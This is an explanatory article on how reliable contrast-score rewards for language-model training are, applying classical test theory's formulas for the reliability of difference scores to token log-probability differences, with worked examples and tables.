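# How reliable are reward signals built from differences between two model scores

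## Rewards made by subtracting log-probabilities, and what reliability means

A contrast score is a reward signal for training language models. It is the difference between the log-probabilities a model assigns to the same text under two different prompts. Contrast scores need no human labels and give a separate number for each word or part of a word. Psychologists have long subtracted one test result from another, and they have a theory of when the difference is mostly error. The theory also applies to language models, but it requires some care in defining what counts as error.

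Language models write in tokens, which are usually words or fragments of words. At each position, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability based on the prompt and the text so far. The probability of a whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities. For a long response this number is extremely small, so people work with logarithms. The log-probability of a token is the natural logarithm of its probability, measured in nats. A probability of 1 has a log-probability of 0, one half has −0.69, and one in a hundred has −4.61. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so the log-probability of a response is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. Subtracting one log-probability from another gives the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities, so a difference of 0.69 nats means that the text is twice as probable in the first case as in the second.

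### One reward for a whole response

Training a model on mathematics or code usually relies on a checker. The model writes a complete response, called a rollout. The checker compares the rollout's final answer with the known one and assigns a 1 or a 0, called an outcome reward.

The most common way to learn from outcome rewards is group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues (2024) introduced in *DeepSeekMath*. For each question, the model generates a group of rollouts, 64 in their experiments. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward from each rollout's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, determines how much training raises or lowers the probability of that rollout's tokens. If two of eight rollouts are correct, and correct rollouts get a reward of 1 and wrong ones 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation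 is 0.43. Each correct rollout then has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58.

An older method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a second network, typically about as large as the first, to estimate how well the rollout is going at each token. GRPO saves memory by dropping that network, but it then gives every token in a rollout the same advantage. *Privileged Likelihood is not Automatically Value* (Nguyen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) criticizes this because a decisive algebraic insight and routine formatting get equal credit. GRPO also lowers the probability of every line in a wrong rollout, even if forty lines are good and only one contains a mistake.

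Another problem arises when all the rollouts in a group are right or all are wrong, because every advantage is then zero and the model learns nothing from the question. Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distilled Reasoner*, trained a small model with GRPO and found that within 100 steps more than half of the batches had no variation in reward. A separate model could be trained to grade each step of a solution, but the labels for that are very expensive. This makes it appealing to use a reward that covers every token and needs only another pass of the same model over text it has already written.

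### Building the contrast score

Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024) illustrate their version with an example in *Direct Large Language Model Alignment Through Self-Rewarding Contrastive Prompt Distillation*. A user writes "I hate my teacher", and the reply so far reads "That is". The positive prompt tells the model to follow strict ethical guidelines, and the negative prompt tells it that it can generate any kind of content, regardless of moral considerations. If the next token is "good", the reply is starting to endorse the hatred, whereas "not" probably leads to a safer reply. So "not" should be more probable under the positive prompt, and "good" under the negative one.

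The contrast score of a token puts a number on this:

contrast score = log p(token | positive prompt, text so far) − log p(token | negative prompt, text so far)

Suppose "not" has a probability of 0.30 under the ethical prompt and 0.10 under the unrestricted one. Its contrast score is −1.20 − (−2.30) = +1.10. If "good" has probabilities of 0.02 and 0.08, it scores −3.91 − (−2.53) = −1.39. Log-probabilities alone would make a poor reward because they are high for any common token in a predictable place. The contrast score is zero for a comma that is equally likely under both prompts, as it should be.

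To get from tokens to whole responses, Liu and colleagues make a strong assumption. They suppose that the contrast score of a token equals the reward of the reply with that token minus the reward of the reply without it. Adding up the scores over the reply then makes all the intermediate rewards cancel. What remains is the reward of the finished reply minus an unknown term that depends only on the question. A second reply to the same question has the same unknown term, so a further subtraction removes it:

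reward of a₁ over a₂ = [log p(a₁ | positive) − log p(a₁ | negative)] − [log p(a₂ | positive) − log p(a₂ | negative)]

Each reward now combines four log-probabilities. If the first reply has log-probabilities of −42 and −55 under the two prompts, and the second has −60 and −51, the reward is 13 − (−9) = 22 nats. As Liu and colleagues acknowledge, the assumption is more plausible for text the model wrote itself, because text from elsewhere may differ in many ways that the prompts don't describe.

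Liu and colleagues use this reward inside direct preference optimization (DPO), a method from *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) for training on pairs of responses in which one is preferred. DPO needs no separate reward model or reinforcement learning. For each response, it subtracts the log-probability under a frozen reference copy from the log-probability under the model in training, then multiplies the difference by a constant. Training raises this value for the preferred response relative to the other one. Liu and colleagues cap the contrast reward at 40 nats in either direction, then use it to set how large the gap between the two values should be.

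### Two-sided scores, one-sided scores and the DPO log-ratio

The score in the teacher example is two-sided because it compares a positive prompt with a negative one. Many recent methods instead use a one-sided score, which compares a prompt containing extra information, such as a reference solution, with the same prompt without it. The extra text, or hint, appears in the scoring prompt but not in the prompt given to the model being trained. DPO's log-ratio, which the DPO paper calls an implicit reward, is also a difference of two log-probabilities, but they come from two different models given the same prompt.

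| Score | Log-probability under | Minus log-probability under |
|---|---|---|
| Two-sided contrast score | the positive prompt or correct hint | the negative prompt or wrong hint |
| One-sided contrast score | the prompt with a hint | the same prompt without the hint |
| DPO log-ratio | the model in training | a frozen reference model, same prompt |

One-sided scores can be negative even when the rollout is correct. Nguyen and colleagues illustrate this with the equation 2z + 3 = 11 and a hint to subtract 3 and divide by 2. The rollout follows the hint and gets z = 4, but its total score is −2.6 with the token values they chose for the illustration. A hint changes the model's wording as well as its answer, so a correct rollout phrased differently can become less probable when the hint is added.

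In *RLCSD*, Pan, Tao and colleagues (2026) therefore compute two one-sided scores, one with a correct hint and one with a wrong hint, and subtract. The log-probability without a hint appears in both and cancels, leaving a two-sided score. If the scoring model is an exact copy of the model that wrote the rollout, a one-sided score isolates the effect of the hint. But Pan and colleagues keep the scoring model fixed while the other model learns, so a one-sided score would gradually come to include the difference between their weights. The two-sided score avoids this because both of its terms come from the same fixed model.

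Bayes' rule gives a reason to expect a two-sided score to track success. A token has one probability among rollouts that will turn out correct and another among rollouts that will fail. The logarithm of the ratio of the first to the second equals the log-odds of success after choosing the token minus the log-odds before. Tokens that improve the chances would therefore score above zero, and better tokens would score higher. Nguyen and colleagues, who set out this identity, caution that a model reading a helpful hint and a model reading a misleading one may not reproduce those two probabilities. The hints may differ in length, formatting, or the numbers they reveal.

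### From contrasting prompts to self-distillation

*RLCD* (Yang, Klein and colleagues, 2023) used opposing prompts to generate text before they were used to compute scores. The usual way to get preference data without human labels was to sample two replies to one prompt and have a model judge which was better, but the replies were often so alike that the judgment was close to random. *RLCD* instead generated one reply under a positive prompt and one under a negative prompt, and labelled the first as preferred without evaluating either. It also advised keeping the prompts as similar as possible on the surface, for instance differing only in "harmless" and "harmful", so that the replies would not differ in irrelevant ways.

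But sampling is random, so the positive prompt sometimes produces the worse reply. Liu and colleagues gave this as their reason for reusing the two prompts to score the replies. Later in 2024, *TIS-DPO* applied the contrast to single tokens, using two models instead of two prompts. One model is more likely to produce high-reward tokens and the other low-reward ones, and the log-ratio of their probabilities for a token estimates its reward. The method limits the range of the estimate to reduce its variance.

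In 2026 the contrast became part of on-policy self-distillation. Distillation trains a student model to match a teacher model's probabilities. In this version, the text comes from the student's own rollouts (on-policy), and the teacher is the same model with a different prompt (self-distillation). In an example from Zhao and colleagues, the student's prompt is to find the derivative of 3x² + 2x − 5 at x = 2, and the teacher's prompt adds a worked solution ending in 14. The teacher only computes new probabilities for the tokens the student has already produced.

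A hint can also be feedback on the model's answer. In *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026) asked a model for a function returning all numbers from 1 to n, and its code included n. They added "Don't include n" to the prompt and rescored the same code. The one-sided score was close to zero for most tokens and negative at the mistake. This example shows the appeal of rewarding single tokens, since an outcome reward would have penalized the whole function.

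Training reinforces a token if its score is positive and suppresses it if the score is negative. Song and Zheng (2026) point out in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* that suppressing a token does not identify a good replacement. If an error in the score flips its sign, training reinforces a token it should suppress, or the reverse.

Newer work keeps the subtraction and sometimes adds to it. *On Repulsive and Attractive Teachers* (September 2026) still defines a token's advantage as its log-probability with the extra context minus its log-probability without it. In June, Pan and colleagues had added a wrong hint, taken from a failed rollout and presented in the same template as the correct one. Yang and colleagues had taken much the same precaution with their prompts three years earlier. For questions about images, *Enhancing Multimodal RLVR with Pairwise Token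 Contrast and Adaptive Trajectory Confidence* (2026) uses four kinds of log-probability for each token, by scoring it with a correct or an incorrect hint and with or without the image.

### True score, error, reliability and validity

In classical test theory, a person who took equivalent versions of a test many times would not get the same score each time. The person's true score is the average over all those repetitions, and the error on each one is the observed score minus the true score. Harvill (1991) gives an example in *An NCME Instructional Module on Standard Error of Measurement*: if a person's true score is 50 and the test's errors have a standard deviation of 2, the person will score between 48 and 52 about two times in three.

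Whether an error of that size matters depends on how much people differ. Reliability is the share of the variance in observed scores that comes from differences in true scores. Suppose a group taking Harvill's test has true scores with a standard deviation of 4. The true variance is 16 and the error variance is 4, so if the errors are random, the observed variance is 20 and the reliability is 16/20, or 0.8. In a group whose true scores have a standard deviation of only 1, the errors are the same size, but the reliability is 1/5, or 0.2, and most of the differences between people's results are due to chance.

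The word "true" is slightly misleading here, because a true score includes any bias that repeats each time the test is taken. The psychologist Julian Stanley, quoted by Harvill, warned that the true score is "not the ultimate fact in the book of the recording angel". For example, a mathematics test written in difficult English will underrate weak readers every time they take it. This consistent bias doesn't lower the test's reliability, but it does lower its validity, the degree to which a score measures what it is meant to measure. Similarly, a contrast score that consistently favoured short, confident phrasing could be highly reliable and still be a bad guide to correct reasoning.

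Nguyen and colleagues observe that a noisy score may be harmful as the only training target but useful as a small addition to an outcome reward, while a systematically wrong score can do harm in either role. Averaging over enough repetitions also reduces random error, but it does not remove a bias present in every repetition.

The difference between two log-probabilities can be imprecise even when each one is precise. Tokens range from almost certain to one in many thousands, so an error of a tenth of a nat would hardly disturb their ranking. But most of that spread is present under both prompts, and the subtraction removes it. The remaining difference can be tiny. Pan and colleagues found that a correct hint moved the log-probability of numerals, operators and mathematical symbols by 0.083 on average, which changes the probability itself by less than 10% in relative terms. An error of a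 tenth of a nat is larger than that average shift. The reliability of the difference therefore depends on how much true difference remains after the subtraction and how much of the error the two scores share.

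## How the reliability of a difference is calculated

Let X be the log-probability of a token under the positive prompt and Y its log-probability under the negative prompt, so that the contrast score is D = X − Y. Each log-probability is a true score plus an error. With T for true scores and E for errors,

D = (T_X − T_Y) + (E_X − E_Y)

The first bracket is the true difference between the prompts for that token, and the second is the error in the contrast score. The reliability of D is the share of its variance across tokens that comes from the true difference.

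### Deriving the formula

The variance of a difference equals the sum of the two variances minus twice their covariance, which measures how far two quantities rise and fall together. This rule applies to each bracket separately:

variance of the true difference = var(T_X) + var(T_Y) − 2 cov(T_X, T_Y)

variance of the error = var(E_X) + var(E_Y) − 2 cov(E_X, E_Y)

reliability of D = variance of the true difference / (variance of the true difference + variance of the error)

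The last line omits the covariance between true scores and errors because it is zero. A true score is an average over repetitions, so the errors average zero for every token and are therefore uncorrelated with true scores.

Subtraction removes the variance that the two scores share. A high positive covariance between the true scores therefore lowers the reliability of D, because most of the true variance is lost, while a high positive covariance between the errors raises it.

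Nobody can observe true scores, so a usable formula must use quantities that can be estimated: the standard deviations of the two scores (s_X and s_Y), their reliabilities (R_X and R_Y) and the correlation r between the two scores. One way to estimate a reliability is to measure everything twice. If the two rounds have the same true scores and unrelated errors of equal variance, the correlation between the rounds equals the reliability, because only the true scores can make the rounds covary, as the textbook chapter *Classical Measurement Errors* shows.

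The remaining step is to assume that the errors in X and Y are uncorrelated. All of the covariance between X and Y then comes from true scores, and

reliability of D = (s_X² R_X + s_Y² R_Y − 2 r s_X s_Y) / (s_X² + s_Y² − 2 r s_X s_Y)

The denominator is the observed variance of D and the numerator is the true part of it. If the two standard deviations are equal, they cancel:

reliability of D = (mean of R_X and R_Y − r) / (1 − r)

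Suppose both scores have a reliability of 0.9 and they correlate at 0.8. The reliability of the difference is (0.9 − 0.8) / (1 − 0.8) = 0.5. It is lower because subtraction removes most of the true variance but none of the error variance. If each score has a variance of 1, then 0.9 of it is true and 0.1 is error. The difference has a true variance of 0.9 + 0.9 − 1.6 = 0.2, which is one ninth of the two scores' combined true variance, and an error variance of 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2.

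| Correlation between X and Y | Reliability of D, if both scores have a reliability of 0.9 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 |
| 0.8 | 0.50 |
| 0.85 | 0.33 |
| 0.9 | 0 |

In the last row the true scores are perfectly correlated and have equal variances, so the true difference is the same for everyone. The course notes *Critique of Difference Scores* give the simplest case, in which a person's true score is the same on two occasions, so the difference between the observed scores is one error minus the other.

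The table keeps the reliabilities fixed and changes only the correlation. In practice the two change together, because error weakens correlations. The observed correlation r equals the correlation between the true scores multiplied by the square root of R_X × R_Y, so making both scores more precise also raises r. Williams and Zimmerman (1996), in *Are Simple Gain Scores Obsolete?*, criticize textbook tables that vary the reliabilities while holding the observed correlation fixed, and suggest holding the true correlation fixed instead. In their example, the true scores correlate at 0.20, and improving the reliability of both tests from 0.30 to 0.75 raises the reliability of the difference from 0.25 to 0.70.

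For given score reliabilities, the difference is less reliable when the true scores are more highly correlated. If the true scores correlate at 0.9, two scores with reliabilities of 0.9 produce a difference with a reliability of 0.47. Both scores need reliabilities of at least 0.96 for the reliability of the difference to exceed 0.7.

### A token example

Some tokens are easier to predict than others under either prompt, so X and Y are very highly correlated.

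Take a hypothetical set of tokens whose log-probabilities have a variance of 4 under each prompt, which is a standard deviation of 2 nats. The reliability is 0.995 under each prompt, and the correlation between the prompts is 0.99. The error in each log-probability then has a variance of 0.02, or a standard deviation of 0.14 nats. That looks negligible next to 2 nats. But the variance of the contrast score is

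4 + 4 − 2 × 0.99 × 4 = 0.08

If the errors are uncorrelated, they account for 0.02 + 0.02 = 0.04 of the difference's variance of 0.08. Half of the variance is error, so the reliability is 0.5. This difference between two nearly perfect measurements is only as reliable as the difference between two tests with reliabilities of 0.9 and a correlation of 0.8.

The true contrasts and the errors in this example both have a standard deviation of 0.2 nats. If the errors are normally distributed, a token with a true contrast of +0.2 will have a negative observed score about one time in six, and training will then lower its probability when it should raise it.

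The formula is also hard to use with numbers like these, because small errors in the inputs change the result a lot. Rounding the reliabilities to 0.99 gives a result of 0, and rounding them to 1.00 gives 1. Sampling error also matters, since a correlation of 0.99 computed from 100 independent tokens will typically be off by about 0.002. Even with the reliabilities known exactly, a correlation of 0.988 gives a reliability of 0.58 for the difference, and one of 0.992 gives 0.38. *The Reliability of Difference Scores in Populations and Samples* (Zimmerman, 2009) used simulations to study how well sample estimates represent the reliability in the population.

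Measuring the contrast score itself twice is safer than using the formula. Cronbach and Furby (1970), in *How We Should Measure "Change"*, define the reliability of a difference as its correlation with an independently observed difference. For tokens, this means computing two complete sets of contrast scores, under different but acceptable conditions, and correlating them.

### Errors that the two scores share

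The standard formula assumes that the errors in X and Y are uncorrelated. Williams and Zimmerman pointed out in *The reliability of difference scores when errors are correlated* (1977) that this assumption does not follow from the definition of a true score. The definition rules out a correlation between true scores and errors, but the errors on two different tests can still be correlated. For example, if someone takes both tests with a headache, both scores may be too low.

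Errors that correlate positively make the difference more reliable, while errors that correlate negatively make it less reliable. In the first example, each score has an error variance of 0.1 and the covariance between the true scores is 0.8. If the errors correlate at +0.5, their covariance is 0.05, and the error variance of the difference falls from 0.2 to 0.1. The true variance of the difference is still 0.2, so the reliability rises to 0.2/0.3, or 0.67. If the errors correlate at −0.5, the error variance rises to 0.3 and the reliability falls to 0.4.

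| Correlation between errors | Observed correlation r | Actual reliability of D | Standard formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| +0.5 | 0.85 | 0.67 | 0.33 |

When shared error raises the observed correlation from 0.80 to 0.85, the standard formula gives a lower reliability for the difference, even though the actual reliability is higher. The error arises because the formula counts the increase in correlation as true variance that subtraction removes, when the increase comes from error that subtraction cancels.

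Williams and Zimmerman's general formula has an extra term for the correlation between the two scores' errors. In their example, the scores have reliabilities of 0.6 and 0.8, and the first score's standard deviation is three quarters of the second's. If the true scores correlate at 0.5, the reliability of the difference is 0.59 when the errors are uncorrelated and 0.85 when they correlate at 0.75.

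Cronbach and Furby show how to correct the standard formula without knowing the errors. They call two observations linked if they come from the same sitting or the same observer, and independent otherwise. Both kinds have the same covariance between true scores, but only linked observations share error. The corrected formula therefore uses the independent correlation in the numerator and the linked one in the denominator, because the observed difference is between linked scores. In the bottom row of the table, this gives (0.9 − 0.80) / (1 − 0.85) = 0.67, which is correct. For a contrast score whose two prompts share a template, one could get the independent correlation by scoring the tokens with the positive prompt in one template and the negative prompt in another.

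Linked errors are usually positively correlated, but Cronbach and Furby describe an exception. If a test measures reading speed and comprehension on the same passages, a person who happens to read faster will probably understand less. Something similar could happen with opposing prompts, for example if accuracy is measured by asking for a "professional" answer in one prompt and an "unprofessional" one in the other. An irrelevant association between the word "professional" and business could make a token more probable under the first prompt and less probable under the second. Subtracting the scores would then add the two errors together.

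Karatoprak Ersen, Lee and Yarbrough (2025), in *Reliability of Difference Scores Obtained from Nested Data*, found strongly correlated errors in real data. They analyzed a questionnaire that 1,517 students in 32 school districts answered before and after a teaching program, to measure how much each district's average had changed. The errors in the two averages correlated at 0.597, partly because the same students and teachers took part both times. The reliability was 0.232 for the first average, 0.319 for the second and 0.364 for the difference, so the difference was more reliable than either average. With the same true scores and uncorrelated errors, the difference's reliability would have been about 0.19. The standard formula gives about −0.6, which is impossible because reliability is a share of variance and can't be negative.

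This is the statistical reason to keep the two prompts alike. Pan and colleagues expect their shared template to shift the model's style in much the same way under both hints, so part of the shift should cancel when the scores are subtracted.

The error in the log-probability without a hint appears in both one-sided scores, so it cancels exactly when one score is subtracted from the other. Suppose all three log-probabilities have independent errors with a variance of 0.02. Each one-sided score then has an error variance of 0.04. The final score also has an error variance of 0.04, because only the errors in the other two log-probabilities remain. Treating the errors in the one-sided scores as unrelated would give 0.08.

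### Errors that repeat at every measurement

When X and Y share errors, the standard formula underestimates the reliability of their difference. An error that stays the same across repeated measurements makes the formula overestimate reliability, because the error is counted as part of the true score.

The textbook chapter *Classical Test Theory and the Measurement of Reliability* gives the example of determining the sex of chicks. A male chick can only be mistaken for a female, so the mistakes can't cancel out, even over many attempts.

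A bias affects reliability only if it differs from token to token, because a bias of the same size on every token has no variance. In the token example, the contrast scores had a true variance of 0.04 and an error variance of 0.04. Suppose half of the error variance comes from the accidental wording of the two prompts, which favors some tokens over others. Scoring every token twice with the same wording repeats these effects, so the two sets of scores will correlate at (0.04 + 0.02) / 0.08 = 0.75. With a new wording each time, the correlation would be 0.5. Which figure is right depends on whether the wording should count as error, and that question needs a separate argument for a language model.

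Karatoprak Ersen and colleagues measured how much reliability can depend on which sources of error are included. A district's average depends partly on which teachers and students happened to take part, and the reliability was 0.364 when both were treated as sources of error. It rose to 0.720 when they left teachers out of the analysis, and to 0.950 when they left out students too. The data were the same in all three analyses, but differences due to an omitted source were counted as part of the districts' true scores instead of as error.

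### Low variance

Reliability is a ratio, so small differences can be as reliable as large ones. *Resolving the Issue of How Reliability is Related to Statistical Power* (Zimmerman and Zumbo, 2015) compares two hypothetical tests. The first has a true variance of 1.43 and an error variance of 0.79. In the second, both variances are four times as large. Both tests have a reliability of 0.645.

Reliability falls when the true differences shrink and the error stays the same, as in the more uniform group taking Harvill's test. Zimmerman and Zumbo calculate the effect of cutting the true variance to a quarter, which halves the typical true difference. Reliability then falls from 0.90 to 0.69, from 0.50 to 0.20, or from 0.10 to 0.03. In the token example, if the hint moved the model half as much, the true variance would be 0.01 and the error variance 0.04, so four fifths of the variance in the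 reward would be error.

Rescaling the contrast scores does not make them more reliable. If an algorithm divides them by their standard deviation, small scores become large, but the true part and the error grow by the same factor. A hint with almost no effect can then produce rewards of normal size that are mostly noise.

The true difference and the error can also shrink together. A model computes a raw score for each token, called a logit, and converts the logits to probabilities. If a token has probability p, a small change in its logit changes its log-probability by about (1 − p) times as much. For a token with probability 0.99, a logit change of 0.1 changes the log-probability by only about 0.001 nats. If the effect of the prompt and the error both act through the logit, a high probability shrinks them by the same factor. Contrast scores for near-certain tokens would then be tiny, but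 comparisons among those tokens would be no less reliable than comparisons among other tokens.

Real contrast scores vary a lot in size between kinds of token. Pan and colleagues found an average shift of 0.083 nats for mathematical tokens and 0.263 nats for style tokens such as "Wait" and "Therefore". The shift for style tokens is about three times as large, which corresponds to about ten times the variance. Suppose for illustration that both kinds of score are normally distributed around zero and have an error variance of 0.005. The reliability would be about 0.95 for the style tokens and about 0.54 for the mathematical tokens, which matter most for correctness.

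Reliability also depends on how much the true gap between the two scores varies across the tokens of a response. *Self-Distillation Zero* (2026) compares a model's log-probabilities with those of a reviser, which sees the response and is told only whether it is correct. Across 200 responses, most of the gap in incorrect ones came from a small fraction of the tokens, while in correct ones it was spread much more evenly. In a hypothetical response of 100 tokens with a total true gap of 10 nats, if every token has a gap of 0.1 nats, the true variance is zero and any variation between the tokens' scores is error. If five tokens have gaps of 2 nats and the rest have none, the true variance is 0.19, and with an error variance of 0.04, the reliability is 0.83.

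A few extreme tokens can make a whole set of scores look reliable. *Anti-Self-Distillation for Reasoning RL via Pointwise Mutual Information* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) plots token probabilities with and without a hint for a model solving competition mathematics problems. Generic tokens had nearly the same probability either way, but the hint lowered the log-probability of some tokens by 20 nats or more. A drop of 20 nats makes a token several hundred million times less likely.

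Suppose 99% of tokens are like those in the token example, with a reliability of 0.5. The other 1% have true contrasts of +10 or −10 nats, equally often, and the same error variance of 0.04. The reliability over all tokens is then 0.96, even though it is still 0.5 for the 99%. A single reliability figure for a contrast score therefore means little without a description of the tokens it covers.

### Unequal variances

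The short version of the formula assumes that X and Y have equal variances. Williams and Zimmerman object that this assumption is the least favorable one for difference scores, and often unrealistic. Before a course, for example, most students may know very little, so their scores are close together. Afterwards their scores may vary much more, because some students learned more than others. In that case, the general formula gives a higher reliability than the short version.

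In the table below, the standard deviation of X increases while both reliabilities stay at 0.9 and the correlation between the two scores stays at 0.8. The table also gives the correlation between the difference and X.

| Standard deviation of X relative to Y | Reliability of D | Correlation of D with X |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 0.72 | 0.89 |
| 4 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

The reliability improves because Y contributes less to the difference. With a ratio of 4, the difference is almost a copy of X, and its reliability approaches that of X. In one of Williams and Zimmerman's examples, the scores have reliabilities of 0.5 and 0.9, and the more reliable score has ten times the standard deviation of the other. The difference then has a reliability of 0.89.

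For students this can be a real gain, since the additional spread may come from what they learned, but for contrast scores it is more suspect. Suppose the positive prompt makes likely tokens likelier and unlikely ones less likely. In the token example, let this raise the standard deviation under the positive prompt from 2 to 2.2 nats, with the same reliabilities and correlation. The reliability of the contrast score then rises from 0.50 to 0.65, but its correlation with the log-probability under the positive prompt also rises, from 0.07 to 0.61. The score now largely rewards tokens for being easy to predict, which the subtraction was supposed to prevent.

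Williams and Zimmerman warn against converting both scores to the same standard deviation because this lowers the estimated reliability. For a contrast score, the lower estimate may be more useful, because the extra 0.15 in the higher estimate comes from true variance that nobody wants to reward.

### Comparing two responses

The same derivation works for the four log-probabilities in the reward that Liu and colleagues use for a pair of replies. The variance of their combination is the sum of the four variances, plus twice the covariance of each pair of terms with the same sign, minus twice the covariance of each pair with opposite signs. Calculating this once for the true scores and once for the errors gives the two variances in the ratio.

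If all four errors are uncorrelated, the reliability can be calculated with a shortcut that *Classical Measurement Errors* credits to Mosier (1943). The reliability is a ratio whose denominator is the observed variance of the combined score, written as a sum of variances and covariances. The numerator is the same sum, except that each of the four variances is multiplied by the reliability of its score. The covariances don't change because they contain no error.

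It is simpler to treat the contrast scores of the two replies as the X and Y of the short formula. If each has a reliability of 0.8 across many questions, and the scores of two replies to the same question correlate at 0.5, the reliability of the reward is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6. Such a correlation is likely because, under Liu and colleagues' assumption, each score includes an unknown term that depends only on the question. For choosing between replies, 0.6 is the relevant figure, because part of the 0.8 comes from differences between questions, which can't show which of two replies to the same question is better.

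Shared errors also make the reward more reliable. If the wording of the prompts affects both replies similarly, so that the errors in their contrast scores correlate at 0.5, the reliability of the reward is 0.75 instead of 0.6. Liu and colleagues sample the first reply under the positive prompt and the second under the negative one, which could also increase reliability. Some questions may drive the two replies much further apart than others, raising one score and lowering the other. If this made the scores correlate at −0.3, the reliability would be 0.85.

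Errors cancel less well when the two replies differ in length. Suppose a particular wording adds an error of 0.2 nats to the contrast score of every token. The error totals 40 nats for a 200-token reply and 30 nats for a 150-token reply, so 10 nats remain after the subtraction. If the errors had the same typical size but were independent from token to token, they would mostly cancel within each reply, and the reward's error would have a standard deviation of only 3.7 nats.

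## Difference scores in tests of people

Psychologists argued for decades about whether difference scores are useful. They agreed on the algebra but disagreed about what values the variances and correlations take in practice, and about whether low reliability matters for every purpose.

### The case against difference scores

Cronbach and Furby began with a bias in raw gains, which are scores after a course or treatment minus scores before it. Bad luck on the first test lowers a student's first score and raises the gain by the same amount. Students with low first scores therefore tend to look as if they improved more than they did. A school that uses raw gains to identify fast learners will pick some students who were only unlucky on the first test.

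Cronbach and Furby thought most studies did not need gain scores. In an experiment with random assignment, researchers can compare the groups' final scores, adjusted for the first scores. To find out what kind of person learns fastest, they can relate final scores to first scores and other characteristics. Gain scores made more sense for finding people who had done surprisingly well, but even then Cronbach and Furby wanted to compare each person with others who had started at the same level.

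A difference can also define a psychological quality. In the Stroop task, people name the ink color of a word, and they are slower when the word is the name of another color. Psychologists use the slowdown to measure how well a person suppresses the habit of reading. Cronbach and Furby saw little reason to assume that plain subtraction was the right formula for such a quality. Subtracting half the baseline score might work better, and only data could show whether it did. They generally advised people with questions about gains to "frame their questions in other ways".

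They also doubted that a test measures the same thing both times. When people learn a physical coordination task, for example, bright people may improve fastest at first because they understand the instructions sooner. Later they have nothing left to gain from understanding the instructions, while others are still catching up, so the same ability goes with large gains early on and small gains later.

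### The reply

Rogosa and Willett answered critics of difference scores in 1983 with an algebraic argument and a worked example. Willett, summarizing the paper in the Harvard Graduate School of Education's *Selected Papers on the Measurement of Change*, calls it a "myth" that difference scores are always unreliable. Zimmerman and Williams had defended gain scores in 1982. Williams and Zimmerman defended them again in 1996, pointing out that few people had estimated the reliability of gains from data. Most critics had put assumed values into the formula, usually equal standard deviations and a high correlation between the two tests.

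Together, those assumptions nearly guarantee a bad result, because they imply that everyone has changed by almost the same amount.

Suppose that true scores on a first test have a standard deviation of 10, that each test has independent errors with a standard deviation of 3, and that true gains are unrelated to true scores on the first test. The table shows what happens as people differ more in how much they gain.

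| Standard deviation of true gains | Standard deviation of second test relative to first | Correlation between tests | Reliability of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.02 | 0.90 | 0.18 |
| 6 | 1.15 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 1.38 | 0.66 | 0.85 |

The errors are the same size in every row. The first row follows the critics' assumptions, and the measured gain there is unreliable because people hardly differ in how much they gained.

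This objection applies more to the textbooks than to Cronbach and Furby. Their formula keeps the two standard deviations separate, and their doubts about plain subtraction would apply even to a reliable gain. Williams and Zimmerman accept that many gain scores are unreliable, and claim only that subtraction does not in itself make a score unreliable. Willett showed in 1989 that measuring each person once or twice more can also greatly improve the reliability of measured change.

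Williams and Zimmerman make a similar argument about how well gains predict other things. In one of their examples, the second test correlates at 0.7 with an outcome, the first test correlates at 0.5 with that outcome, and the two tests correlate at 0.5 with each other. If the first test's standard deviation is a fifth of the second's, the gain correlates at 0.65 with the outcome. If the standard deviations are equal, that correlation is 0.2. The second test alone correlates at 0.7, so subtracting the first test makes the prediction slightly worse even in the favorable case.

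### Six people who improve equally

In a comment on the 1996 article, Lloyd Humphreys stressed that a gain depends entirely on the two scores that produce it, and doubted that gains were reliable. Another comment, Collins's *Is reliability obsolete?* (1996), instead questioned whether reliability was the right criterion. If everyone in a group changes by the same amount, a test can measure that change precisely and the change scores can still have a reliability of zero, because there are no true differences in how much people changed.

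Suppose six people each truly improve by 10 points, and researchers measure the improvement twice, with a new pair of tests each time.

| Person | First measured gain | Second measured gain |
|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 11 |
| B | 11 | 9 |
| C | 10 | 8 |
| D | 12 | 11 |
| E | 8 | 10 |
| F | 10 | 11 |

All twelve measurements are within two points of the true value. But the correlation between the columns is exactly zero, so the gains in the first column don't help predict who will gain most in the second. The group still clearly improved. The gains in the first column average 10 with a standard deviation of 1.4, so the standard error of the average is 0.58 and the average is about 17 standard errors above zero.

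Williams and Zimmerman, in *Commentary on the Commentaries of Collins and Humphreys*, accepted Collins's point with a small correction. With no error, reliability is zero divided by zero, which is undefined, but any error, however tiny, makes it zero. They added that the same thing happens without subtraction. If six people have the same true score of 100 on a single test, and the errors are around one ten-billionth of a point, the reliability of that test is also zero. They blamed the classical definition of reliability, which in their view does not match what people mean by precision.

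Overall and Woodward (1975), in *Unreliability of difference scores*, had come across the same puzzle in significance tests. They found that a test of an average difference can have the most power, meaning the best chance of detecting a real effect, when the reliability of the difference scores is zero.

To see how this can happen, suppose the six people's true gains still averaged 10 but had a variance of 16, while the error variance stayed at 2. The reliability would rise from 0 to 16/18, or 0.89. But the standard deviation of the observed gains would also rise, from 1.4 to 4.2, and the average would be only about 6 standard errors above zero. Differences between people count as signal in the reliability formula, but they add noise to an estimate of the average. Overall and Woodward (1976), in *Reassertion of the paradoxical power of tests of significance based on unreliable difference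 scores*, added that zero reliability is only the extreme case of a continuous relation.

Other psychologists worried that people would take this as permission to measure badly. In *Some comments on the relation between reliability and statistical power*, Humphreys and Drasgow (1989) objected that the statistical model behind the paradox rarely suits psychological data. In a rejoinder, *Paradoxes, contradictions, and illusions*, they argued that a powerful test of a difference still requires reliable measurement of the outcome. They were right that error still matters. If the errors in the six people's gains had a standard deviation of 20 points, the average gain would be only 1.2 standard errors above zero, and the improvement would be easy to miss.

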